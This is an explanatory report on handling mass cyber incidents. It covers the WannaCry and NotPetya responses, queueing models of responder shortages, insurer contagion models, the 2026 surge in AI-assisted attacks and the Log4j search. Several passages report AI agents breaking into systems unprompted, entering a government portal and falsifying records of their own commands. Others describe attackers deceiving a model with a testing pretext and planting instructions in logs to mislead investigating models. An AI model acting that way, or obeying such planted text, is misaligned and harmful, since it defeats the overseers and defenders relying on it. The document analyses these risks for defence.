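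Staff found other ways to communicate. NHS Improvement telephoned trusts' chief executives, and front-line staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. Trusts and national bodies told the National Audit Office that WhatsApp had worked well. However, WiredGov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee called the methods "improvised and haphazard". WhatsApp works well for people who already have each other's numbers. Companies that ran IT for GP practices (family doctors' surgeries) complained to Smart that the response had relied on existing relationships, and officials struggled to reach GPs outside office hours.

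That evening a researcher activated the kill switch. NHS England had asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had patched its machines or dealt with the infection. NHS England had no way to check this, so it created one that day. It ended the major incident at 5:30 pm on Friday 19 May.

The officials told MPs that the emergency system had worked very well once it started. The committee's chair replied that it had worked "with a bit of luck", and the timeline supports that view. Within hours of the declaration, the kill switch stopped WannaCry from locking more machines, so nobody knows how well the system would have worked against an attack that kept spreading all weekend.

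### What the health service could count

The person in charge needs to know how big the event is, but in May 2017 the numbers came mostly from NHS trusts' own reports, and nobody collected some of them.

| What WannaCry affected | Number | Count or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts with locked devices | 34 of 236 | Count |
| Trusts with disruption but no reported infection | 46 | Count |
| Further trusts whose systems contacted the kill switch | 21 | Count; some may only have been running security checks |
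| GP practices with infections | 595 of 7,454 | Count |
| Cancelled appointments that NHS England identified | 6,912 | Count up to 18 May, without follow-up appointments |
| All cancelled hospital appointments | About 19,494 | Estimate |
| GP appointments cancelled, patients diverted to other emergency departments | Unknown | Nobody collected the figures |

NHS England reached its estimate by assuming that hospitals had cancelled follow-up appointments at the usual rate of about 1.8 for every first appointment. If hospitals postponed routine check-ups before anything else, the true number would be higher. The trade journal HSJ found that 34 trusts confirmed at least 14,778 cancellations between them, more than twice the official count, which makes the estimate look plausible.

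Even the simpler figures varied. On the first day NHS England listed 37 trusts as infected, and it later reclassified three of them. The National Audit Office counted 25 acute trusts (those that run general hospitals) among the infected, while Smart counted 27. These differences are too small to matter to a commander. The number of trusts that had not yet reported mattered far more, and no one could have known it on the Friday afternoon.

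### How analysts group incidents

Analysts group incidents by what the incidents have in common. Timing is usually available first, because it requires no technical investigation. Indicators of compromise, such as a network address that appears in several victims' logs, take longer to find but are more specific. An address that only the attacker uses is strong evidence of a link, but one that belongs to a large cloud company might serve thousands of unrelated customers.

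If two victims have the same malware, the same cleaning method will probably work for both. Shared malware is weaker evidence that they have the same attacker, since criminals buy, copy and steal each other's programs. If victims were breached in the same way, such as through one flaw or one supplier, responders know which route to close everywhere and can warn organisations that have not yet been breached.

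Responders grouping incidents therefore need to ask both whether the same remedy will work and whether the same people are responsible. With PHP2Shell, all the owners of vulnerable servers needed the same patches, but the attacks probably had more than one culprit. The Hacker News reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) that an attacker had used the flaws to reach password data at a European government body, apparently with the help of AI agents, while suspected North Korean hackers were scanning the internet. According to its *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), a suspected China-linked attacker, also using AI, took full control of 25 servers.

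Before analysts can group incidents, they have to know that the incidents are real. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that during PHP2Shell, the security firms Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October but would not say whether anyone had broken in. Its rules count a failed attempt as "active exploitation". This is a sensible basis for telling people to patch, but a government deciding whether to declare an emergency would need to know whether any attempts had succeeded.

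The firmest early evidence came from decoy systems run by the AI company Perplexity. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that Perplexity's researchers could show an attacker had run commands on a decoy rather than just crashing it. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Expel, called this the best confirmation so far. It came about a week after the alarm, whereas in 2017 the alarm came hours after the first victims were hit.

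### The misreading of NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. It contained code from Petya, a ransomware program from 2016, and spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. Many people therefore took it for ordinary ransomware or for WannaCry again, and both mistakes led to bad advice.

A victim of ordinary ransomware can consider paying, or can keep the locked machines and hope someone finds a key. Some NotPetya victims paid, but within about a day researchers at the security firms Kaspersky and Comae concluded that the malware was built to destroy, since even its makers could not have unlocked the files. Victims who spent that day negotiating or waiting could have used it to start rebuilding.

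Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. An IT manager who relied on the comparison with WannaCry and checked only for patches could have lost the network.

NotPetya's ransom note also suggested the wrong kind of attacker. Criminals who want ransoms usually attack whomever they can, so the note gave victims no reason to suspect their Ukrainian accounting software. It made the attack look like a matter for the police, though the American and British governments later blamed the Russian military.

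The mistaken grouping of NotPetya with WannaCry was still influencing officials seven months later. NHS Digital's deputy chief executive told the Public Accounts Committee that repairs made after WannaCry had protected the health service from later attacks through the same vulnerabilities, and the chief information officer took "some comfort" that it had escaped NotPetya. The repairs may have helped. But NotPetya came in through software for firms that paid taxes in Ukraine. Few English hospitals would have had any reason to install it, so the fact that NotPetya didn't reach them was poor evidence that their defences worked.

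The health service communicated much better in June. NHS Digital told Digital Health that it had sent out a notice within an hour, saying it knew of the threat and had no reports of victims in health or social care. The notice was useful even though NHS Digital was still calling the malware "Petya" in September, because nothing in it depended on identifying the malware correctly.

### When every intrusion looks different

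If AI agents used new scripts and new addresses for every victim, which no known campaign has fully done, analysts would lose the signs they rely on most and would have to use others that are harder for an attacker to vary.

The flaw is the most dependable of these when all the attacks exploit the same one. An agent can keep rewriting its tools, but it still has to use that flaw to get in. But the attacks on the South Korean banks had no single flaw in common, and CrowdStrike linked them by a network address instead.

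Timing becomes less useful for recognising a mass event as attacks become more common. If cheap AI agents raised the hypothetical 50 ransomware attacks a year to 5,000, the average two-hour period would contain 1.14 of them, and four or more would start in the same period by chance about once every three days. A cluster that size, almost conclusive in 2017, would then be very weak evidence. Analysts would have to look for larger clusters, or for a jump within one sector or among the users of one product.

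The list of victims can help show whether separate incidents are part of one event. Attacks on seven financial institutions in one country within a few weeks form a pattern even if the tools used have nothing in common. AI agents may choose victims by the software the victims run, so analysts should compare the victims' products and suppliers as well as their industries. But analysts can only compare victims they know about, and in the Seoul police case most victims had reported nothing.

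AI companies' records could reveal links between attacks that no victim could see. If one customer's account sent agents against 30 organisations, as in the GTG-1002 spying campaign, the company that runs the model can connect all 30 even if the attacks left no common trace. These records would be a new and potentially very good source of evidence, but they would have large gaps because an attacker can split the work among several companies' models or run a free one privately.

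If AI agents change both file fingerprints and addresses, analysts can't use them to group attacks, however many analysts compare them. Grouping attacks by flaw, timing and victims becomes harder but would still work if more victims reported faster, at least until there were too many unrelated attacks to pick out the related ones.

Agents make it easier to mistake one campaign for many. Each victim then investigates alone, and no one declares an emergency because no one sees more than a local incident. If a thousand victims each spend 40 hours finding the cause, as in the earlier hypothetical, the duplicated work could approach 40,000 hours.

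They also make it easier to commit the opposite mistake and treat unrelated cases as one. So many people have copies of the hacking tool ARTEX that finding it at two victims is weak evidence that they had the same attacker. Two gangs that use the same AI model may also end up with similar scripts. Responders who wrongly link cases may send some victims the wrong fix, or announce that the danger is over when the police have arrested only one of several gangs. Irei used the label "Black October" for PHP2Shell and other flaws that AI had discovered. That label groups flaws by how they were found, which doesn't help someone deciding what to patch.

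A commander can limit the damage from both errors by declaring an emergency based on how much help is needed. If sixty hospitals need investigators in the same week, someone has to coordinate the response, whether there is one attacker or sixty. The commander can declare the emergency before the analysts agree on how to group the incidents, and the analysts can keep revising the groups without restarting the response. Instructions about a particular fix should wait for better evidence, or at least carry a warning that they may change.

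### Who leads when nobody knows who attacked

In 2017 responders could assume that a person had released the malware, but they no longer can since July 2026, when agents that nobody had ordered to attack broke into Hugging Face. A mass event may now come from an attacker, a faulty agent, or both. For example, a criminal could use passwords that a faulty agent had left exposed, though nobody has documented a mass event of this sort.

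Whether the cause is an attacker or a faulty agent affects what responders should do in the first hours. If it is an attacker, they would want to keep their plans quiet, preserve evidence for the police and expect a second attempt. If it is a faulty agent, the quickest remedy may be to call the company that runs it and ask them to stop it. Responders who do not know the cause can treat the intruder as hostile while asking the main AI companies whether any of their agents are on the victims' networks. A denial would not rule this out, since OpenAI took about two months to discover that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal.

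The choice of leader should not wait until investigators know whether an attacker or a faulty AI agent caused the event. NHS England was a good choice during WannaCry in 2017 because it knew which emergency departments had to stay open, which would have been just as useful if a faulty agent had locked the computers. The police or the intelligence services can pursue an attacker under the same leader. The AI company should also take part in the response, since it may have the best records and be the only one able to shut the agent down. But it should not lead, because it could be blamed for the event and others would have to check its account.

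An event that hits hospitals, banks and power companies together is harder to manage, because NHS England could lead only the health response. A government would have to decide in advance who leads across all the sectors. The national cyber agency is the obvious candidate to lead the technical work, but whether a hospital or a bank gets help first is a political judgement, and a minister or senior official would have to be accountable for it.

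Whoever leads the response will need people to relieve them. Smart observed that a cyber attack can be both long and intense, unlike a major traffic accident, which is intense but over within hours, or a strike, which is long but slow. NHS England's IT team had no on-call rota in May 2017, and its staff came in voluntarily. AI agents can work through every night of an event, so a response that depends on the same few volunteers would fail sooner.

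### Judging readiness from outside

A board member, journalist or MP can ask when an organisation last rehearsed its emergency plan, who took part and what changed afterwards, even though they usually cannot read the whole plan, parts of which are often secret. The health department and three national health bodies held a rehearsal in December 2017, and Smart recommended one every year. The worst confusion in May had been between national bodies and local hospitals. A rehearsal without hospitals would have missed much of it, so Smart also asked local organisations to run their own.

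A ready organisation can also name the person authorised to declare an emergency at any hour, and a deputy. It has one number for victims to call. After WannaCry, the health service told any organisation that suspected an attack to contact NHS Digital's security centre first. The centre would assess the risk within an hour, and the chief information officer would then decide with the emergency leads whether to declare an emergency. An outsider can also ask for a time limit on the first public message, which NHS Digital set at 60 minutes.

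The contact route that works without email is the easiest to test. NHS Digital set up text alerts to trusts' chief executives and IT directors. Whoever runs such a system can send a test message on a Sunday evening and count the replies within half an hour. This can help find outdated numbers before an incident.

An organisation's assessment of its own readiness deserves less weight. NHS Digital had found that NHS trusts tended to overestimate how well they could manage an attack. None of the 88 trusts whose security it inspected before WannaCry passed, and its deputy chief executive told the Public Accounts Committee in February 2018 that all 200 inspected by then had failed. The standard was high and covered security in general, so failing it did not prove that a trust would respond badly to an attack, but it was a reason to seek evidence beyond the trust's own assessment.

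For incidents involving AI agents, an outsider should also ask whether the national cyber agency and the main AI companies have each other's emergency numbers, and whether someone answers at night.

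## Matching responders to the load

Whoever takes charge of a mass event will probably have too few response teams to send to the victims. The size of the shortage depends on how fast cases arrive, how long each one takes and how similar the cases are. Simple arithmetic shows why a shortage can appear suddenly, and why shortening each case can help more than adding people.

### Why waits rise so steeply

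Queueing theory is the mathematics of services in which customers arrive irregularly and may have to wait, such as checkouts and hospitals. For incident response, let λ (lambda) be the number of new cases per day, c the number of teams, and μ (mu) the number of cases that one team finishes per day. All the teams together can finish cμ cases a day. Utilisation, ρ (rho), is the share of that capacity that the new cases use up:

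ρ = λ / (cμ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 40 teams and each case occupies one team for 10 days. One team can finish a tenth of a case per day, so all 40 can finish 4. If 3 new cases arrive each day, ρ = 3 / (40 × 0.1) = 0.75. On average, 30 teams are busy and 10 are free.

The spare teams are worth their cost because cases do not arrive evenly. With an average of 3 cases a day, some days have none and others have 7. Spare teams can take the extra cases immediately, so victims don't have to wait. As ρ gets close to 1, there are too few quiet days to clear the backlog from busy ones.

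The table shows the long-run average wait, calculated with a standard formula that assumes cases arrive at random, vary in length, and get help in the order they arrive.

| New cases per day | Utilisation | Average wait for a team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | About 80 minutes |
| 3.6 | 90% | 1 day |
| 3.8 | 95% | 3.3 days |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 8 days |
| 3.96 | 99% | 23 days |

Increasing the load from 3 cases a day to 3.6 adds a fifth to the work and one day to the wait. A further increase to 3.96 adds only another tenth to the work but 22 days to the wait. At 4 or more cases a day, the queue grows for as long as cases keep arriving at that rate. A manager whose teams are busy 90% of the time may think the firm is running efficiently, even though one bad month could cause it to fail its clients.

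### Two hundred cases at once

Now suppose that one piece of malware hits 200 organisations in this imaginary country on the same Monday, and that each needs 10 team-days of work, or 2,000 team-days in total. Ordinary cases still occupy 30 teams, so the 10 spare teams would need 200 days to handle all the new cases, and the average victim would wait more than three months.

| What changes | Teams free for the burst | Team-days of work in the burst | Days to clear it |
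|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2,000 | 200 |
| A shared cause cuts each burst case to 2 team-days | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Twenty extra teams arrive | 30 | 2,000 | 67 |
| Both of these | 30 | 400 | 13 |
| Ordinary cases grow to 14 team-days | None | 2,000 | Never |
| Ordinary cases grow, and twenty extra teams arrive | 18 | 2,000 | 111 |

The shared cause helps more than the twenty extra teams do. To clear the burst in 40 days by hiring alone, the country would need 40 extra teams, so it would have to double its force during an emergency.

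Longer ordinary cases hurt the response most, although they are unrelated to the burst. Three new cases a day at 14 team-days each require 42 teams, and the country has 40. The backlog would grow by about one case a week even without the malware. With the malware, no team would ever be free to help the 200 new victims unless responders abandoned ordinary cases.

The example understates the difficulty by assuming that every team is equally good at every case and that extra teams are available on the first day. It also overstates the difficulty in some ways, since many victims would repair their own systems rather than wait six months. Still, it suggests that countries got through the older mass events partly because the cases looked alike.

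AI agents that vary their attacks from victim to victim, as some already partly do, could remove this saving. If only half of the 200 cases resembled one another, the work would take 1,200 team-days and the burst would last 120 days. If none did, the burst would last the full 200 days, and better sharing of findings would do little to shorten it.

### A WannaCry-like epidemic among an insurer's customers

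Malware reaches its victims at different times, so the number of response teams needed depends on how many victims need help at once. Caroline Hillairet of ENSAE Paris and Olivier Lopez of Sorbonne University have modelled this for insurers, whose cyber policies often promise expert help as well as money. Hillairet explained in the Joint Research Initiative on Cyber Risk's *The challenges of Cyber Insurance* (2022) that an insurer may run out of experts if an attack hits many policyholders together, and that the delay causes further losses, including more damage to the victims' systems. The insurer AXA helped fund the research.

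*Propagation of cyber incidents in an insurance portfolio*, by Hillairet and Lopez, sets out the original model, which treats the worldwide epidemic, its effect on one insurer's customers and the response as separate parts. The epidemic part is borrowed from the study of disease and classes every system as susceptible, infected or removed. A removed system no longer passes the malware on, even if its owner needs months to recover.

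Hillairet, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber contagion*, developed a fuller version that divides the economy into groups. For a single group, with s susceptible and i infected systems at time t, their equations reduce to:

ds/dt = −η(α + βi)s

di/dt = η(α + βi)s − γi

Here β measures how readily an infected system infects others, and γ measures how quickly infected systems stop spreading the malware. The term α covers attacks that do not spread by contagion. The protection factor η starts at 1 and falls as people learn of the threat and defend themselves. In the original model a protected customer was completely safe, but the later version allows for imperfect protection, because a large organisation may not fix everything quickly.

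An insurer's customers are a tiny part of the world's computer users, so the model assumes that they catch the malware from outside rather than from one another. At any moment each customer that has escaped so far faces the same risk of infection, h(t) = η(α + βi). The chance that a customer becomes a victim at some point in the epidemic is then:

ν = 1 − exp(−∫h(t)dt)

With n customers, the insurer should expect nν victims, with a variance of nν(1 − ν). If it has 10,000 customers and ν is 5%, it should expect 500 victims, with a standard deviation of about 22. The insurer could therefore predict its number of victims quite well if it knew the course of the epidemic, but nobody knows that in advance.

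The last piece is a random length of time for which each victim needs immediate assistance. Counting the victims whose need has begun but not ended gives the demand for teams at each moment. This demand does not include time victims spend waiting for help, so the insurer still has to compare it with the number of teams it can send.

In the presentation *Cyber insurance* (2021), Hillairet and Lopez simulated an attack like WannaCry on 10,000 policyholders, who reacted quickly, at medium speed, slowly or not at all. They estimated the main parameters from WannaCry data, according to the survey *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022). At the peak, up to about 200 policyholders, or 2%, needed immediate help at the same time. An insurer with 40 teams could help only one in five of them. Hillairet and Lopez recommend using the peak to decide how much technical assistance to arrange.

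The peak also depends on where the attack begins. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, give results for an attack as intense as WannaCry. It reaches 8.9% of service companies if it strikes all sectors evenly, but 20.4% of them, along with nearly all mining companies, if it starts in mining. An insurer with 10,000 customers in services would have 886 victims in the first case and 2,037 in the second.

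The figures for mining are hard to take literally because the researchers inferred the links between industries from economic statistics, which Hillairet and Lopez warned do not fully reflect the real connections. Still, an insurer that prepared for only one version of the attack could be wrong by a factor of two. In one simulation, infections in the mining sector peaked after ten hours, which leaves time to call in teams already under contract but not to find new ones.

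Others have taken up the approach. In *An epidemiological model for silent cyber accumulation risk assessment*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui Tangi and Peyrat model total losses with the insurer's capacity to intervene as a parameter. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) applies epidemic modelling to both insurance and company growth.

All these models describe malware that spreads like a disease, but AI agents need not behave that way. WannaCry spread from infected machines to new ones, so it slowed as vulnerable machines ran out or their owners protected them. The agents that attacked South Korean banks did not spread from one bank to the next. In the equations, α would represent such a campaign, and it could stay high for as long as somebody pays for the agents. If the agents also break into each victim differently, no single fix will bring η down. The equations could still describe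 such an event, but with parameters estimated from WannaCry they would greatly underestimate how long it lasts.

Another model, the Hawkes process, may suit the agents better. In it, each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, so attacks cluster even if no malware passes between the victims. Hillairet and Lopez describe it as a way to model ordinary cyber claims, which cluster. An insurer could use it to estimate how many teams a run of busy months would require, but would need new data on AI-driven attacks.

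### The shortage of October and November 2026

In October 2026, which some in the industry call "Black October", many response firms ran out of responders. The best account is a Reuters survey of 16 response, technology and insurance companies, published in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). On 29 October an Asian client, an American firm facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies all asked the Israeli firm Sygnia for help, but it had nobody to send. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, said it turned away as many victims that day as in the first half of the year.

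The large American companies had the same problem. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), Troy Bettencourt, who runs incident response at Palo Alto Networks, said that even the company's subcontractors were fully booked and that it was moving staff from other projects. Charles Carmakal, the technology chief of Google's response firm Mandiant, said response firms were turning away most of the companies that approached them, according to a machine-written French summary of an NBC News report, Le Fil IA's *submergées par les cyberattaques, les pontes de la cybersécurité refusent des clients* (2026).

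The pressure continued after October. By mid-November, Greg Davison had spent a weekend taking calls from companies under attack, and the response firms he called for help were fully booked (Hogg, 2026, *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*). In December, Palo Alto Networks' researchers were still warning that security teams would have to reorganise to handle the work (Jones, 2026, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*).

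Almost everyone in these accounts sells incident response, and stories about a shortage of responders help sell contracts that guarantee access to them. It therefore matters what each firm counted.

| What the firms counted | Change they reported |
|---|---|
| Requests for help | GuidePoint: five times as many calls from regular customers; Wiz: three times as many requests |
| Cases or incidents | Cisco: more than double its 2026 average; Kroll: up 72%; LevelBlue: up 60%; Rapid7: up 41%; Booz Allen Hamilton: up 27%; Sophos and Huntress: flat |
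| Severe incidents only | Rapid7: level |
| Hours billed | Sophos: up 23% |

Requests rose much more than cases, and neither is a good measure of how many organisations had a break-in. A victim who rings five firms before one accepts adds five requests but only one case. A firm that is already full cannot take on more cases, however many victims there are. The true increase probably lies between the two. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported a doubling of breaches, but that was the top of the range in the Reuters survey, where many firms put the increase at between 30% and 100%.

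Even the lower figure would cause a crisis. In the illustrative country with 40 teams, a 30% increase raises new cases from 3 to 3.9 a day, and the average wait eventually rises from 80 minutes to eight days. A 100% increase brings 6 cases a day to teams that can finish 4, so about 60 victims would be waiting after a month.

Independent figures are scarce. The British prime minister said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Canadian government reported AI attacks on its systems. Both governments were victims with no commercial interest in the claim, but their statements don't include the number of attacks. An insurer's count of claims or a national agency's count of reports would be better evidence, as long as the definition of an incident was the same before and after October.

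The dissenting firms provide some of the most useful evidence, because they had a commercial reason to agree. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 doubted that AI was helping hackers to overwhelm defenders, since minor intrusions had jumped but severe ones had not. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier, but it billed 23% more hours. This suggests that the average case took longer, though clients may also have bought extra precautionary work. If cases in the illustrative country took 23% longer, about 37 of the 40 teams would be busy even with no more victims.

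Bettencourt described a far larger change, in which investigations that one consultant could once handle needed teams of 5 to 20 people. A team of five uses five times as much of the firm's capacity per case if it takes as long as the one consultant did, but no more than before if it finishes in a fifth of the time. Bettencourt didn't say how long the investigations took, so the actual increase is unknown, but firms would have had less reason to empty their other departments if they were only splitting up the same work.

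Much of the extra work did not involve a break-in. Samantha Lewis, who leads the threat research team at the security firm Armadin, told Sabin that the team had spent days going through hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP2Shell flaws, and that many did not work. Meanwhile, customers wanted to know whether they were exposed.

Several people in the industry were most worried that the surge had no visible end. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Reuters that work used to ebb and flow but is now "not really ebbing". Kroll's head of incident response said demand had been seasonal but was now rising every month. Emergency staffing works when a quiet period follows, because people can rest and the backlog can shrink. If incidents keep arriving at the higher rate, firms need a permanently larger workforce.

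One of the American companies that Sygnia turned away decided to pay its attackers, Segal said, but the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." AI had evidently helped the gang break into more companies than its members could negotiate with. This limits how many ransoms the gang can collect, but all its victims still need somebody to investigate and repair their systems.

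### Where extra responders could come from

Surge capacity means responders who can join quickly when the usual ones are busy. Most schemes meant to provide it would work well for a single large victim, but in a mass event several of these schemes would try to hire the same people.

| Source | How soon | How much it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retainers | Hours | Only as many teams as the firm employs | Every client may call on the same day |
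| Mutual aid between companies | Days | A few specialists from each member | The helpers may be victims too |
| Volunteer and state reserves | Days | Small teams | Volunteers have other jobs |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Up to two days for an answer, then travel and set-up | Perhaps a hundred or so cases a year | It hires from the same private firms |
| National agencies | Hours for advice, longer for a visit | A few of the most important victims | Vacancies and many other duties |
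| AI tools | Minutes, if already installed | Potentially very large | Errors, cost and shared dependence |

**Retainers** are contracts in which a client pays in advance for the promise of help within a fixed time. A firm can sell more of them than it could honour all at once. Suppose a firm has ten teams and 400 clients, each of which calls about once every two years. If each case occupies a team for ten days, five or six teams will usually be busy, and the firm can nearly always respond on time. If one flaw then hits a tenth of its clients on the same day, the firm will need 40 teams, four times as many as it has.

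In *Catastrophic Cyber Risk Expert Panel Discussion* (2023), insurance specialists advised insurers to line up investigators and breach coaches (lawyers who guide a victim through the response) before a catastrophe. This is good advice for any one insurer, but if they all sign up the same firms, the agreements will change which victims get help first without adding any responders. A buyer can ask a firm how many clients it has promised to help at once and how many teams it has.

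**Mutual aid** is an agreement between companies to lend one another staff. American electricity companies have long sent repair crews to one another after storms, and they have a similar programme for cyber attacks. A storm in Florida leaves crews in California free to help, but Xavier Servel of AXA pointed out in the Joint Research Initiative on Cyber Risk's collection that a cyber event can easily reach another continent. Mutual aid therefore works best between organisations that use different software, because they are less likely to be hit at the same time, although their staff will take longer to learn each other's systems.

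**Volunteer and state reserves** exist in Ohio, Michigan and Estonia, among other places. American governors can also call on the National Guard. Minnesota's governor did so in July 2025, four days after St Paul discovered an attack that the city and the companies it had hired could not handle alone. Volunteers are cheap and often very skilled, but the skilled ones tend to work in security already, and in October 2026 their employers would have wanted them all at work. Reserves help most when they recruit people whose normal jobs can wait, such as computing teachers or retired engineers.

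**The EU Cybersecurity Reserve** was created by a law that took effect in February 2025. The EU signs contracts with private response firms in advance, and member states can ask for their help after a serious incident. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received €36 million to run the reserve for three years, or €12 million a year. If a responder costs €2,000 a day, which is a guess, that buys 6,000 person-days a year. Teams of five could then handle 120 cases a year at 10 days each, a little over half of the burst in the example.

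Money is also less of a constraint than people. A reserve contract is valuable to a hospital in a small country because it gives the hospital a claim on a good firm it might otherwise never reach. But the contract adds responders only if the firm hires more people because of the guaranteed income. Otherwise, the hospital gets a team that would have gone to someone else.

**National agencies** can advise thousands of organisations at once but can visit very few. The US agency, CISA, was short of staff well before the surge. According to the Daily Herald, an internal memo from November 2025 described it as "hampered by an approximately 40% vacancy rate across key mission areas". CISA planned more hiring, so the gap may have narrowed by late 2026, but new staff would have had less than a year to gain experience before October.

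An agency might do more good by directing other organisations' teams than by sending its own. Suppose two firms have 20 teams each, all busy 90% of the time, and their clients wait nearly three days on average. If the firms shared one list of victims, and whichever team came free took the next case, the wait would fall to about one day without any new staff. Victims in October had to call firms themselves, and some firms may have had a team free while a victim was calling another firm. Competing firms would need a trusted outsider to run a shared list, and clients with retainers would object to losing their place.

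All these schemes depend on responders who can keep going. Some defenders told Sabin that they expected the fight to last another 12 to 18 months. If exhaustion put 4 of the illustrative country's 40 teams out of action, only 6 would be spare, and clearing the burst would take 333 days instead of 200. Rest days and relief staff would therefore do a lot to keep the queue short, even though rest days seem to reduce capacity in the week people take them.

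### AI tools as extra responders

Many firms are looking to AI for the rest of the capacity they need, because responders take months to recruit and years to train. Lewis told Sabin that the number of people needed to defend against the attacks "starts to become entirely untenable". An AI tool can read logs, compare them with known attacks, write search rules and draft reports, and anyone who has paid for it can start many copies at once.

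Early trials found that AI tools saved analysts a lot of time on small tasks. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared 148 analysts who investigated two simulated alerts with or without an AI tool. Analysts with the tool finished 45 to 61% faster and were 22 to 29% more accurate. The tool's maker, Dropzone AI, paid for the trial. Deciding whether an alert is serious is also a much smaller job than working out what an intruder did over several weeks.

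In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested AI agents working alone on 589 questions about the logs of simulated attacks on an invented company. The best model scored 37% in July, and a newer one scored 56% by October. At that rate of improvement, results from 2025 are a poor guide to how many errors the best models make now.

The most realistic evidence on AI help for investigators comes from METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The AI helpers were often unreliable, but they let each investigator get through about 70 very long records a day, which would have been impossible by hand. Computing cost roughly $300 per record, which OpenAI could afford but a housing association with a stolen database could not. Nobody repeated the investigation without AI, so there is no direct measure of the time saved or of what the AI helpers missed.

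Even a modest cut in the work per case could shorten an emergency considerably, because it frees teams from ordinary cases and also reduces the work in the burst. Suppose that in the illustrative country, finding the cause takes 4 of the 10 team-days that each case needs, and that AI cuts this to 2. Each case then takes 8 team-days. Ordinary cases occupy 24 teams instead of 30, which leaves 16 for the burst, and the burst shrinks to 1,600 team-days. Clearing it takes 100 days instead of 200, so cutting the work per case by a fifth halves the length of the emergency.

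Errors add work. If an AI tool wrongly indicates that the intruder has gone, the victim reconnects its systems, the intruder comes back, and a team has to start again. In the example, the time saved would disappear if one case in five needed the full 10 team-days again. Firms should therefore track how many cases they reopen as well as how fast they close them.

Some of the work will also be hard to automate for practical reasons. AI cannot help much with a server whose logs nobody kept, and it cannot replace a machine at a hospital in person. Someone with authority has to agree to shut down a payroll system. As AI speeds up the investigation, these tasks will take up a larger share of the response time.

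### When every defender uses the same model

Thousands of organisations may soon rely on a few AI models to investigate their incidents. A fault in one of those models could then disrupt many defenders at once. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because so many companies used it.

The simplest failure is that the model becomes unavailable when everyone needs it. The company that runs it may lack the computing power for a sudden rush, or may itself be a victim of the attack. The model's safeguards may also block responders by mistake, because taking apart malware looks a lot like building it. The GTG-1002 attackers told Claude that they were testing their clients' defences, so a model provider has good reason to distrust that explanation. During an emergency, responders need a way to prove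 their identity quickly.

Insurers already face a comparable problem with cloud computing. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 47% of companies ran important work on Amazon's cloud, so its failure could affect nearly half of an insurer's customers. They think this estimate is pessimistic because a large provider's servers are unlikely to all fail together. An AI company's servers may also be unlikely to all fail together, but copies of one model share the same faults wherever they run.

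A shared mistake is harder to notice than an outage. Suppose a model misjudges 5% of the 200 cases in the burst, or ten victims. A second model that is equally good but tends to make different errors should catch nearly all ten when it checks the work. Another copy of the same model may make the same ten mistakes. Ten organisations would then reconnect infected systems that both checks had wrongly cleared.

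Attackers could cause such mistakes deliberately. An intruder who can write to a log can insert instructions or false explanations for the investigating model to read. The agents at OpenAI had already learned to falsify records of their own commands. An attacker who found wording that misled one popular model could leave it on every victim's network, and every defender's tool that used that model would fail in the same way. For mass incidents this is still a projection, but it would take the attacker very little effort.

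Using models from two companies helps with outages and some of the errors. It will help less if both models were trained on similar data or both providers use the same cloud. Responders also need to keep enough people who can investigate without AI. Bettencourt said that staff at Palo Alto Networks were exhausted and afraid that AI would take their jobs. If firms let such people go because the tools have shortened cases, the 40 teams in the example will become 30, with none to spare on the day the tools stop working.

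## Finding out which systems are exposed

When a flaw in a widely used component becomes public, every organisation has to find its own copies before it can patch them. Organisations with no copies have to search just as thoroughly to confirm it, so the search can be enormous even if there are few break-ins. The best-documented example is the search for Log4j in December 2021.

### How Log4j got into so many products

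Developers used Log4j to record what a program does, instead of writing their own code, because it was free, easy to use and effective. They downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

The flaw came with a feature that an outside contributor offered in July 2013. Log4j's volunteer developers reviewed and accepted it the same month. The Board concluded that someone with the right security experience could have spotted the danger, but the volunteers did not have the resources for such a review.

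Most products that contained Log4j got it indirectly. Suppose a hospital buys a billing program. The program's developers built it on a ready-made web framework, the framework relies on a search tool, and the search tool uses Log4j. Nobody at the hospital or the billing company chose Log4j, and they may never have heard of it.

Google (2021) measured these dependency chains in Maven Central, the main public library of Java software. Only about a fifth of the affected packages used Log4j directly. In the rest, Log4j was at least two levels down, often five and sometimes as many as nine.

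Long chains also delay repairs. Java packages usually name an exact version of each component they use, so maintainers have to update the chain one package at a time, from the bottom up. If a fix has to pass through five packages and each maintainer has a 90% chance of updating, it reaches the top only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). By 19 December, ten days after the flaw became public, a quarter of the affected packages had a fixed version.

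### Why companies could not locate it

Progress Software could write to its MOVEit customers because it knew who they were. The Apache Software Foundation, the charity that supports Log4j, had no list of users, which is normal for free software. It could only publish a fix and hope that the right people noticed.

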